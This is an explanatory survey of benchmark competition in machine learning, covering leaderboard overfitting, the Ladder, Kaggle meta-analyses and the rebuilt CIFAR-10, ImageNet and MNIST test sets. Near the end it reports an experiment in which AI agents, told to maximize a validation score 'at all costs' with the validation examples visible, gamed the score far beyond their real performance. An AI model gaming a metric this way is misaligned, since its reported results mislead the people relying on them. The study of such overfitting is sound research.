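# Benchmark competition in machine learning as a collective improvement loop

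## How shared tests and leaderboards drive machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs derive their rules from examples, as a spam filter does from messages that people have already sorted. Researchers mostly judge a new method by its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed task with data and a scoring rule that everybody uses to compare methods. Programs learn from one part of the data, the training set, which competitors may use however they like. The other part, the test set, is kept out of training and used only to score the finished model. A public leaderboard then ranks the submitted models by score. Whoever comes top publishes the method, others copy it, and the next round starts from there.

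Over decades, this routine has been an improvement loop run by people. Someone proposes a change, researchers score it on a public test, and the field keeps what scores higher. People have long argued about whether higher scores meant better programs, and there is a long record to draw on. That record is now also useful for understanding the automated research loops of 2026, in which AI agents propose and test changes with little human intervention.

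### Where the practice came from

In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers working on pattern recognition, much of it machine reading of printed and handwritten characters, tested their programs on whatever data their own laboratory had. Mendon-Plasek (2020), in *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, describes how little the resulting percentages meant. John Munson's group at Stanford Research Institute had a program that correctly read 80% of the hand-printed characters of four writers who were not in its training data. Munson knew that this figure depended on how the group had collected and digitized the characters, and that comparing it with another laboratory's figure was dubious.

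At Bell Labs, Bill Highleyman and a colleague, Kamentsky, created a shared dataset by having 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then putting the 1,800 characters on punch cards. Highleyman later offered to mail a copy to anyone who would pay for reproduction and shipping. Orr and Kang (2024) recount in *AI as a Sport* that Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method on hand-printed characters, but Highleyman and Kamentsky got 19.6% when they repeated it on the shared cards. Bledsoe then tried the method on the same cards, training on 40 of the writers and testing on the other ten, which is probably the first documented split into training and test data. Highleyman considered the collection a temporary standard and said that a proper one should be better thought out.

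Shared testing faded in the 1970s and returned in the 1980s because artificial intelligence had promised more than it delivered and funders no longer believed its reports. In 1986 Charles Wayne, a program manager at the US defense research agency DARPA, restarted funding for speech recognition on the condition that a neutral body, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would prepare the data and that success would be judged by results on it. The program produced TIMIT, about five hours of speech in which 630 people each read ten sentences. It was first released on CD-ROM in December 1988, already divided into fixed training and test sets. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, quotes the computational linguist Kenneth Church on a side effect of this testing. Researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing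 themselves every hour. They had discovered hill-climbing, which means repeatedly making changes and keeping those that raise a score.

In 1987 David Aha, a graduate student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of machine learning datasets online for anyone to download. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that splitting data into training and test sets was already an old practice. The new practice was for everyone to reuse the same datasets as benchmarks. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) recall that evaluation sections were unusual in computational linguistics papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later.

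### The parts of the loop

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break a benchmark into a prediction problem, a standard dataset with its split, a metric and a public leaderboard. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) adds that a community of researchers must adopt the test as its shared way of comparing methods. Without that community there is no improvement loop, because nobody is proposing changes or copying the good ones.

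Almost anyone can propose a method for a benchmark. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million for a program that predicted its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own did. Both academics and hobbyists entered, and 5,169 teams made 44,014 submissions over nearly three years. The scoring followed fixed rules and didn't require a judge to understand an entry or find it elegant. Netflix kept about three million ratings secret, using half to run the leaderboard and the other half to pick the winner.

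Nobody is in charge of deciding which methods the field keeps. A method survives if other people adopt it, and a leaderboard gives them a reason to. Matrix factorization, for example, describes each viewer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts ratings by combining the two lists. Researchers had proposed it for film recommendation by 1998, although it is usually credited to the Netflix contest. According to *Datasets*, the contest made it clear that matrix factorization beat the usual approach of looking for similar viewers or films, which had not been clear before. So the loop can be useful just by selecting among existing methods.

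The leaderboard for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, let readers pick out individual techniques to adopt, as well as whole methods. Yann LeCun, one of the benchmark's creators, kept the list on a personal website. A copy from February 1999 has 28 entries, with error rates from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier down to 0.7% for an ensemble of neural networks. Several methods appear twice, with and without a particular technique. For example, straightening slanted digits before classifying them cut the error of one nearest-neighbor method from 5.0% to 2.4%, and that of the linear classifier from 12.0% to 8.4%.

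Church and Hestness criticized this kind of selection, writing that the literature was turning into "a giant leaderboard", where publication depended on numbers and explanation counted for little. A change that raises the score gets published whether or not anyone knows why it works.

Eventually a benchmark saturates, meaning that top scores are too close to the ceiling to separate models. On MNIST, for example, the best methods now get about 99.87% of the digits right, which leaves 13 mistakes in 10,000. Somebody must then build a harder benchmark and persuade others to use it. Good datasets are expensive, and researchers are hard to persuade because they have to report results on the old benchmark if they want to claim progress over work that used it. Orr and Kang note that new datasets often end up as supplements to the old favorite, even when their makers designed them to fix its faults.

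### In what sense the field improves itself

Each round of benchmark competition produces trained models and shared code that researchers can build on in the next. For example, a researcher who wants to recognize animal species can adapt a network that someone else trained on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labeled photographs, using far fewer examples than training from scratch would require. As these models and code get better, the field improves its own means of making progress. In that sense, "self-improvement" is a fair description of the field as a whole.

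"Improvement loop" is a poor description of any single model in the competition. People chose the goals and built the tests, and they could abandon both, as Netflix did with its contest to predict star ratings. The winning entry of 2009 combined 104 algorithms, but the company never put it into service because its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work. Netflix had also begun streaming films in 2007 and could see what customers watched, when they paused and whether they finished, so predicting star ratings mattered much less. The leaderboard did not reflect this change, and people outside the contest had to notice that its target was out of date.

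### How a score rises without the ability

A benchmark score is a measurable stand-in for the ability one wants, and it can be a poor measure of that ability from the start. Church and Hestness report that their colleague Jack Godfrey saw a large gap between how systems did in academic contests and how they did on the tasks that sponsors cared about. Competition can widen such a gap. Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, counts it among the critics' standing objections but also seeks to explain why benchmarks worked anyway.

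The law gives no mechanism, and for machine learning the mechanisms are known. It helps to write down what a score is supposed to estimate. For a model f and a test set of n examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y, the measured error is the average

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the scoring rule, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. What one wants to know is the expected error R(f), the average over all the examples that the same source could ever produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the measured error is a valid stand-in for the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one unchanging source, and there must be enough of them.

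Adaptive overfitting is the inflation of a score that occurs when earlier scores on the same test examples guide design choices, so that the model is no longer independent of the test. Suppose a team scores 81.2%, changes something, scores 81.5% and keeps the change. Some of the gain may be real and some may be due to chance in those particular examples, but the team cannot tell how much. After hundreds of such steps, the chance gains can add up. In a blog post on competitions, Google described how the public score eventually keeps rising while true performance no longer improves. *Datasets* quotes a 1973 textbook that called the practice a form of "training on the testing data". Theorists have since put bounds on how much it can inflate scores.

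Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, breaks the same condition more directly. A model can then answer those questions from memory. This can happen without leaderboard feedback or intent, because developers train language models on text from the internet, where many benchmarks are also available. Orr and Kang cite a finding that one widely used collection of training text contained test examples from GLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding.

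A shortcut is a decision rule that works on a benchmark but fails when a chance regularity in the data is absent. It is harder to catch because it leaves all three conditions intact. If every cow in a photo collection stands on grass, a model that has learned to detect grass will do well on the test set. It will do equally well on a million new photographs from the same source, so the measured error is a good estimate of the expected error. But the model will miss a cow on a beach, and more test data of the same kind cannot expose this fault.

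The remaining kind of inflation comes from reporting the best of many noisy scores. Every test set is finite, so every score depends partly on luck, and the highest of many scores tends to overstate the model's skill. This happens even if nobody changes a model in response to a result.

### The score and the ranking

Some of these faults distort the scores on a leaderboard more than the ranking. If a new test set is harder, every model may lose five points and the best one may still rank first. *Datasets* even denies that it is scientifically meaningful to say the best programs now classify images with 95% accuracy, because the figure depends so heavily on which images one collects. Practitioners mostly need the ranking anyway, to decide which kind of model to try first.

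Giving two models the same test also makes their ranking more reliable, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, and only those on which they disagree affect the comparison. If two models each answered 80% of 10,000 questions correctly and their errors were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of nearly 0.6 points. If they disagreed on only 400 questions, the standard error would be 0.2 points. Sharing a test does not remove the effect of contamination in the same way, since contamination can raise one model's score but not the other's, making the ranking wrong as well as the scores.

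When two systems have nearly the same score, their ranking may be due to chance. The top two error rates on the 1999 MNIST list, 0.7% and 0.8%, differ by ten images, while chance alone would move either count by eight or nine. As Church and Hestness complain, leaderboards rarely report error bars, so readers may mistake a tie for a real difference.

### The best of many scores

It is easy to calculate how much luck adds to a winning score in a simple case. Suppose several models each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. The standard error of one score on n questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), or 0.4 percentage points for 10,000 questions and 2.8 points for 200. The scores roughly follow a bell curve centered on 80%, so the highest of 10 scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above 80%, and the highest of 100 is about 2.5 above it.

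| Questions in the test set | Standard error of one score | Average excess, best of 10 | Average excess, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points | 1 point |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 4.4 points | 7 points |

On the small test, someone who tries 100 equally good models can expect to report about 87% for a model whose true accuracy is 80%. Going from 10 tries to 100 raises the reported score less than the first 10 did, so the size of the test matters more here than the number of attempts.

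Real models tend to get the same hard questions wrong, which shrinks the excess. If every pair of the 100 models disagrees on just 4% of the questions, as in the example of the 400, the average excess falls to 0.35 points on the large test and 2.5 on the small one, about a third of the figures in the table. Real differences in quality shrink it further, because a model that is well ahead would win without luck.

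The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of examples and report its score on another, where its earlier luck doesn't count. Contest organizers can do this by running the competition in phases. Pavão's *How to judge a competition* discusses phases, error bars and test set size as ways to keep chance from affecting the result.

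## Kaggle: what repeated use does to a test set

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, randomly splits each contest's test set into a public part and a private part, and contestants don't know which examples belong to which. Every entry gets a score on each part. During the contest, contestants see only their public score, and they can keep changing their models to raise it. The private score, which is hidden until the contest closes, decides the winner. Contestants can't adapt their models to scores they haven't seen, so if many entries do much better on the public part than on the private part, adaptive overfitting is a likely reason. In theory, the difference could be very large.

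### How much reuse can inflate a score

Suppose first that someone fixes k models before seeing any test scores. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how often luck can mislead. The chance that one model's accuracy on n test questions is more than ε away from its true accuracy is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The chance that this happens to at least one of k models is at most k times as large. Setting that equal to a small probability d and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − d, all k measured accuracies lie within

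ε = √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

of the truth. With 10,000 questions and d = 0.05, this comes to 2.3 percentage points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. Because k is inside a logarithm, testing many more models adds little error.

The guarantee fails when each model depends on earlier scores. A contestant would build a different model after scoring 81.5% than after scoring 81.2%, so the calculation must cover every model the contestant might have built in response to any series of scores. A test with n questions can return n + 1 different scores, so there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possibilities for the kth model. With this number in place of k, the logarithm no longer keeps the error bound small, and the bound grows roughly as √(k/n). On 10,000 questions, it is 6.6 points after ten submissions and 68 points after 1,000.

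*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack that achieves the growth this bound allows. Suppose the test has 10,000 yes/no questions and an attacker submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. Each list scores close to 50%. The attacker reverses all the answers in each list that scores below half, which raises its score above half. (Blum and Hardt discard these lists instead, which works slightly less well.) The lists now average 50.4%. The attacker then takes a majority vote on each question. On average, 504 of the 1,000 lists are right about a given question, and chance typically moves that number by 16, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. The combined list scores about 60% on the leaderboard, but its true accuracy is 50%, because the attacker has learned nothing about other questions.

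The first 1,000 lists don't violate the guarantee, since the attacker could have written them all in advance. Only the final list, which depends on the scores of the first 1,000, violates it, and by a wide margin.

| Lists submitted, on 10,000 questions | Error bound for models fixed in advance | Inflation from the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 10 points |
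| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 29 points |

Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but this doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker only needs scores accurate to about 1/√n, which is one percentage point here.

### Leaderboards that reveal less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that reports only clear improvements. If a submission beats the best earlier score by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the contestant learns only that the change didn't help enough. With a margin of one percentage point, there can be at most about 100 improvements, however many submissions someone makes. The feedback can therefore lead to far fewer possible models, and the error bound grows only with the cube root of log(kn)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the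 number of test examples.

That bound is loose for tests of ordinary size. Leaving out constants, it gives about 12 points for 1,000 submissions on 10,000 questions, which is no better than the damage from the attack, but a million submissions raise it only to about 13. The Ladder also did much better in a simulated attack with 4,000 public labels, where the inflation was no more than expected from the luckiest of k random lists. Each improvement makes the next one harder to get by chance, so few random lists count as improvements.

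An ordinary contest would lose little by using the Ladder. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets the margin with a significance test. The top ten stayed the same except for a few swapped places, and the differences were not statistically significant. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a way to make the Ladder overfit severely on small test sets.

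Another approach is to add noise. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues present Thresholdout, a method that compares a model's results on the training data and the test set. If the results are close, the researcher receives only a confirmation; otherwise, the researcher receives a score with a carefully chosen amount of random noise. The noise hides the small fluctuations that the majority vote exploits, and it reduces the worst-case error from roughly √(k/n) to k^(1/4)/√n. But in 2019, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt reported in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that benchmarks and competitions still widely used ordinary test scores.

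### What happened in 120 competitions

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification competitions. These were selected for having at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline and using one of five common metrics, each with at least ten competitions. Plain accuracy was the metric in 34.

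They found little overfitting. For each accuracy contest, they averaged the difference between public and private accuracy over all submissions. Most of these averages were between −2 and +2 points and fell about evenly on both sides of zero, as expected from chance. Where there were signs of overfitting, the effect was typically under 1 point. A contest on predicting voting outcomes had 35,247 submissions, the most of any accuracy contest, and its public and private scores stayed close even among the top 10% of entries.

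A speech recognition contest is a harder test, because it had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples. Here √(k/n) is well above 1, so the worst-case theory doesn't rule out any public score. Yet the top 10% of entries scored about a point better on the private part than on the public part. This is a slightly unfair test of the theory, since many teams made the submissions, each team had detailed feedback only on its own, and Kaggle limits how often a team can submit.

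Five accuracy contests had larger gaps, but Roelofs and colleagues found explanations other than adaptive overfitting. In a contest on recognizing surfaces from robot data, the organizers confirmed that the public and private parts contained different kinds of data. Another contest's test set had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. In the other three, either the public or the private part had only 90 to 209 examples, so the scores were very noisy. The gaps in these five contests also shrank among the very best submissions, whereas adaptive overfitting should have made them grow. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively recommend using at least 10,000 test examples.

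The evidence is less clear among the top entries. In a contest to predict purchases from the insurer Allstate, the top 10% of entries had accuracies around 55%, and their public scores were about 1 percentage point too high. For a single model chosen in advance, chance would typically produce a gap of a quarter of a point. Some of the excess probably comes from selecting the highest of many noisy scores rather than from adaptation to the test set.

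Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often a random split of the test set would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. In most of the four accuracy contests with the most submissions, improbably large gaps were more common than chance would explain. They were most common in the top 10% of entries and least common in first submissions, when teams had had the least opportunity to adapt to the test set. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern. But the calculation treats submissions as independent, and in a test set of 200,000 examples even a trivial gap is unlikely to arise by chance. Contestants probably did overfit in some contests, but rarely by enough to matter.

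In later data, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) similarly found that public and private scores generally rise and fall together over a contest, though both can vary considerably.

Even small gaps can move teams with nearly equal scores many places in the final ranking, so Roelofs and colleagues studied scores rather than changes in rank.

Kaggle provides limited evidence about other benchmarks. Its contestants know that a hidden test will decide the prize, so they have a good reason not to chase the public score. Researchers who publish results on a benchmark with a single test set have no such reason, so the new test sets for ImageNet, discussed in the next section, are an important second check.

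### Why the worst case did not happen

One explanation is that competing models are very similar. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. As in the earlier example of 100 models, luck matters less when models agree this often.

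Mania and colleagues calculated how many models one could test on 50,000 images with a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The limit is 257,397 if the calculation ignores the similarity between models, and about four times as many if it includes it. The limit rises to about 100 million if one also assumes that some images are easy for every model and that errors on the rest are independent.

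These figures are for models fixed in advance, and they cover only a few rounds once people react to exact scores. A test of 50,000 images can return 50,001 scores, so two rounds of feedback could lead to 2.5 billion different third models. If contestants learned only whether each model was an improvement, 100 million possibilities would cover 26 rounds. Similarity between models therefore helps, but it can't explain the Kaggle results unless contestants also ignore most of the detail in their scores.

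Models resemble each other partly because researchers share code, ideas and habits. Mania and colleagues point out that the majority-vote attack is similar to a normal practice, since contestants often combine the models that scored best. But those models mostly agree, whereas two lists of random guesses agree on only half the questions. There is also some evidence of similarity in Kaggle's photo contest. Blum and Hardt split the test data in different ways, saw the top 50 scores move together, and inferred that the best entries failed on much the same examples.

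Another explanation is that many benchmarks have more than two possible answers. A random guess among 1,000 categories, as in ImageNet, is rarely right, so its score gives little information about the correct labels. Feldman and colleagues proved that, for someone who starts with no knowledge of the labels, the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. Their best attack on ImageNet, which used a good existing model, gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions on 50,000 images. On the same number of yes/no questions, the majority vote would gain 10 points.

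This protection comes from the task and doesn't depend on who is competing. A good model weakens it, though, because the right answer is often among the model's top two guesses, and choosing between them is almost a yes/no question. The protection also cannot explain most of the Kaggle record. Of the 120 contests, 40 used area under the curve, a metric normally used for problems with two classes, and these contests also showed little overfitting.

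The remaining explanations are about how contestants search. The majority-vote attack requires someone to remember 1,000 scores and weight them all equally. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) modeled people who pay more attention to recent results, so that the influence of an old score shrinks by a factor λ at each step. If λ is well below 1, only a limited number of past scores matter, and with a suitable scoring procedure the error again grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. As λ approaches 1, the person forgets less and less, and this protection disappears. Zrnic and Hardt found a similar effect for people who stick to their first impressions. Both results are theorems about idealized people, and whether they explain Kaggle depends on how quickly real contestants forget.

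Blum and Hardt suggested that people who check only whether a new model clearly beats their previous best, and ignore the rest of the score, are in effect applying the Ladder algorithm themselves.

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, developed the same idea starting from the finished model. They imagined explaining a model to an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created. If a short explanation is enough, the model cannot contain much information about that test set. Most successful methods seem easy to describe briefly, as a familiar type of network with a few changed settings.

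Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested both ideas on AI agents, which unlike people can start again with no memory of earlier attempts. One agent improved models on eight datasets using scores from a validation set (examples used to compare models during development). Another model compressed the agent's strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent then rebuilt the model from the note and the training data, and in 38 of 41 cases it came within 5% of the original result or beat it. In a separate experiment, agents that learned only whether each model was an improvement did at least as well on all eight datasets as agents that saw full scores. The exact digits in a score, which make the worst case possible, were therefore of little use for finding good models.

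The same agents overfit badly when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize the validation score "at all costs". In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data, and fresh agents could not reproduce any of these gains from a short note. The experiment shows that these agents' good results depended on how they searched and what they could see. It changed both the instructions and the access to data, so it doesn't show how much harm either would do alone, and reading the answers is a much more direct way to overfit than learning from a leaderboard. Explanations based on human habits also need not hold for agents that can submit without limit.

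## CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: new test sets after a decade of competition

For almost ten years, researchers competed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks for recognizing what is in a photograph, and little stopped them from tuning their models to the test images. If reusing a test set makes its scores unreliable, that should have happened here. Four researchers checked by building new versions of both test sets from new photographs.

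### The race on two benchmarks

CIFAR-10 dates from 2009. It has 60,000 color images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Models train on 50,000 of them, and the other 10,000 are the test set.

ImageNet is a much larger collection, with more than 14 million images. Its makers ran a yearly contest from 2010, and the 2012 data became the standard version: 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organizers never released the test labels and limited how often a team could submit answers for scoring. But anyone could download the validation labels, and most papers report accuracy on the validation images, so these became ImageNet's test set in practice. Researchers also use them freely while developing models. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) notes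 that the official example code for PyTorch, a popular programming library, scores a model on these images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version.

Scores rose quickly. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular in 2012, gets 56.5% of the ImageNet validation images right, and the best model of 2018 gets 82.9%. Top-5 accuracy is a more lenient measure, on which a model is right if the correct label is among its five best guesses. The best contest entry reached 89% top-5 accuracy in 2013 and 93% in 2014, and the best model of 2018 reached 96%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 88.5% for an early neural network to 98.4% in 2018.

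### Rebuilding the tests

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the original procedures as closely as they could. The CIFAR-10 images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that its makers had found by typing some 75,000 nouns into search engines. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 image to its noun and took new pictures from Tiny Images in the same proportions. For example, the most common noun among the airplanes was "stealth bomber", so the new test set also has many stealth bombers. One researcher selected images by following the instructions given to the original student labelers, and another checked the selection. After removing near-duplicates of the old images, they had a test set of 2,000 images.

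For ImageNet, the researchers searched Flickr, the main source of the original validation images, mostly for photographs from the year after the original collection ended. This gave 208,145 candidates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, picked the photographs that showed a given category from grids of 48, as workers had done for the original. At least ten people judged each candidate, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some of the old validation images, so the researchers could choose new images with similar selection frequencies. They chose ten per category, or 10,000 images. They ran no models on the new images until both test sets were finished.

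### Three reasons for a lower score

A model might do worse on the new test because tuning had inflated its old score, because the new images are harder, or because of chance. With R̂ again standing for measured error and R for expected error, the rise in error from the old test to the new one is the sum of three parts:

R̂_new − R̂_old = (R_old − R̂_old) + (R_new − R_old) + (R̂_new − R_new)

The first part, the adaptivity gap, measures adaptive overfitting. The second, the distribution gap, arises when the new images differ in kind from the old ones. The third is sampling error, which is rarely more than one percentage point on 10,000 images and so can't explain a large drop.

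Comparing models of different ages can at least partly separate the drop in accuracy due to adaptivity from the drop due to the new images, which a single model's scores can't do. Later models came after many more rounds of tuning on the same test, so they should have the largest adaptivity gaps. If much of the apparent progress was overfitting, their lead over older models should shrink on new images. In an extreme case, scores on the old test would keep rising while scores on the new one stayed flat.

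### Lower scores, same ranking

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Old test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (a method without deep learning) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 (2015) | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (2018) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
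| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 (2015) | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

These are large losses. The top-5 accuracy of the best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90%, about the level of the 2013 and 2014 contest winners.

But the ranking hardly changed. Among the 34 CIFAR-10 models, the top four kept their order and none moved more than four places. On ImageNet the leader fell to third, but the new top three were within about a tenth of a point of each other.

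The old score also predicts the new one closely. In percentages, the best-fitting lines are

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The linear fit for ImageNet implies that a model with 70% accuracy on the old test gets about 57.5% on the new one, and a model with 80% gets about 68.6%. A ten-point gain on the old test therefore corresponds to about eleven points on the new one. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) had already found a similar pattern. They tested 30 models on new images, and the best model's lead over a standard ResNet grew from 4 points on the old test to 8 on the new one.

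Growing overfitting would have lowered these slopes. If a quarter of every gain came from exploiting chance features of the old test images, a ten-point gain on those images would mean a gain of only 7.5 points on new images of equal difficulty. The slopes were above 1, so they show no such loss.

A harder test can by itself widen the accuracy gaps between good models, so these results don't show that newer models cope better with unfamiliar pictures. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer rises with skill minus difficulty along a cumulative bell curve. On this scale, 50% accuracy is 0, 84% is 1 and 98% is 2. If the images become harder by half a unit, 84% falls to 69% but 98% falls only to 93%. The better classifier's lead grows from 14 points to 24, although neither classifier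 has changed.

On this scale, the random-features model and the best CIFAR-10 model in the table are 1.08 apart on both the original and new tests. On ImageNet, the gap between AlexNet and PNASNet shrank slightly, from 0.79 on the original test to 0.74 on the new one, equivalent to about 1.5 points of accuracy for PNASNet. Either overfitting or greater variation in the difficulty of the new images could explain this decrease.

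### How the new ImageNet images became harder

Small choices in collecting photographs greatly affect accuracy. Recht and colleagues made two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates, using images that more workers had picked.

| New ImageNet test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old images | 73% | −11.8 points |
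| Only images that at least 70% of workers picked | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-picked images in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets have correct labels, yet average accuracy is 14 points higher on the easiest than on the hardest. That gap is about as large as the range of scores among all the tested networks that improved on AlexNet.

A flaw in the matching made the matched set slightly harder than the old one. Recht and colleagues estimated each image's selection frequency from about ten workers, so many estimates were too high or too low. Nobody had yet filtered the Flickr candidates, and many were poor examples of their category. A candidate that 80% of the workers picked was therefore quite likely a mediocre image whose estimate was too high by chance. The old ImageNet images had already passed a filter, so an 80% estimate for one of them was more likely to be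 too low. Matching the estimates therefore paired good old images with slightly worse new ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who discovered the problem in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), compare it to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and finding that a few come up heads every time by chance.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the selection frequencies again with 40 workers per image. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas the original study had found a slightly higher average for the new ones. They then estimated how accurate models would be on new images with the same true selection frequencies as the old. Reweighting the images by the 40-worker measurements cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical model that also allowed for the remaining noise in those measurements cut it to 3.6 points, plus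 or minus 1.5.

So most of the drop came from how the researchers selected the images. The remaining 3.6 points may include some overfitting, real differences between the photographs, and biases that Engstrom and colleagues did not model, such as some workers being more willing than others to select any image.

The correction also weakens the argument from the slope. For the ImageNet models that Engstrom and colleagues tested, the slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09). Without overfitting, the slope should be near 1 if the new test is only slightly harder. However, the range includes 0.92, and at that slope about 8% of each gain would have failed to carry over.

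### Overfitting that affects every model equally

Comparing old and new models can miss one kind of overfitting. If tuning had inflated every score by the same amount, the fitted line would be lower but its slope would not change. Recht and colleagues acknowledged this and said a proper check would need new images from exactly the same source as the old ones.

As a partial check, they set aside 50,000 ImageNet training images, trained a ResNet-50 on the remaining training images plus the usual validation images, and tested it on the images they had set aside. They did this five times with different images. Top-5 accuracy was about 92.6% each time, compared with 92.5% on the usual validation set. If years of reuse had inflated scores on the validation set, accuracy should have been higher there than on images that had not served as a test. This is good evidence against inflated scores, but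 not conclusive, since researchers may also have tuned their methods to suit the training images, which came from several search engines and not mainly from Flickr.

In *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári tested for overfitting without collecting new images. They shifted the ImageNet test images by up to five pixels, looking for shifts that made a model fail. They then weighted the failures so that the error rate should match the ordinary one if the model was independent of the test images. An overfitted model should show a higher error rate on the shifted images. Neither a VGG network, a design from 2014, nor 120 retrained copies of ResNet-50 showed any sign of overfitting, but the method may be too weak to detect it. When applied to the VGG network's own training images, the method detected that the network had fitted them only when it used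 all 1.27 million, and not when it used about as many as the test set contains.

MNIST, the benchmark of handwritten digits, came closest to the check that Recht and colleagues wanted. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits in the 1990s, released only 10,000 and lost the rest, so nobody had tuned a model on the other 50,000. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) rebuilt all 60,000 from the US government handwriting collection that the digits came from. They adjusted their image processing until the rebuilt training digits matched the official ones almost exactly.

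Error rates were slightly higher on the lost digits than on the official test. A simple neural network's error rose from 1.61% to 2.02%. The best model's rose from 0.24% to 0.32%, and it remained the best. Two other networks swapped places in the ranking, but they had differed by only four digits in 10,000 on the official test.

Some of the increase may have causes other than overfitting. Almost half of the official test digits came from 48 Census Bureau employees, whose writing was comparatively clean. A nearest-neighbor method, which has very little to tune, also had a higher error rate on the lost digits, 3.19% instead of 2.95%. Even if overfitting caused the whole increase, it added less than half a percentage point to these error rates after 25 years of use.

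### Why the ranking outlasts the scores

Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to testing models on the same examples. Suppose one model misreads 200 of 10,000 digits and another misreads 170. The first misreads 40 digits that the second gets right, and the second misreads 10 that the first gets right. One can then say with 95% confidence that the second model is better, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. The error rates themselves become unreliable much sooner. After only 50 experiments, the first model's 2% error rate is uncertain by half a percentage point either way, which is more than the difference between the two models. Like the earlier bounds for models fixed in advance, these figures don't fully account for researchers using earlier test results to choose what to try next.

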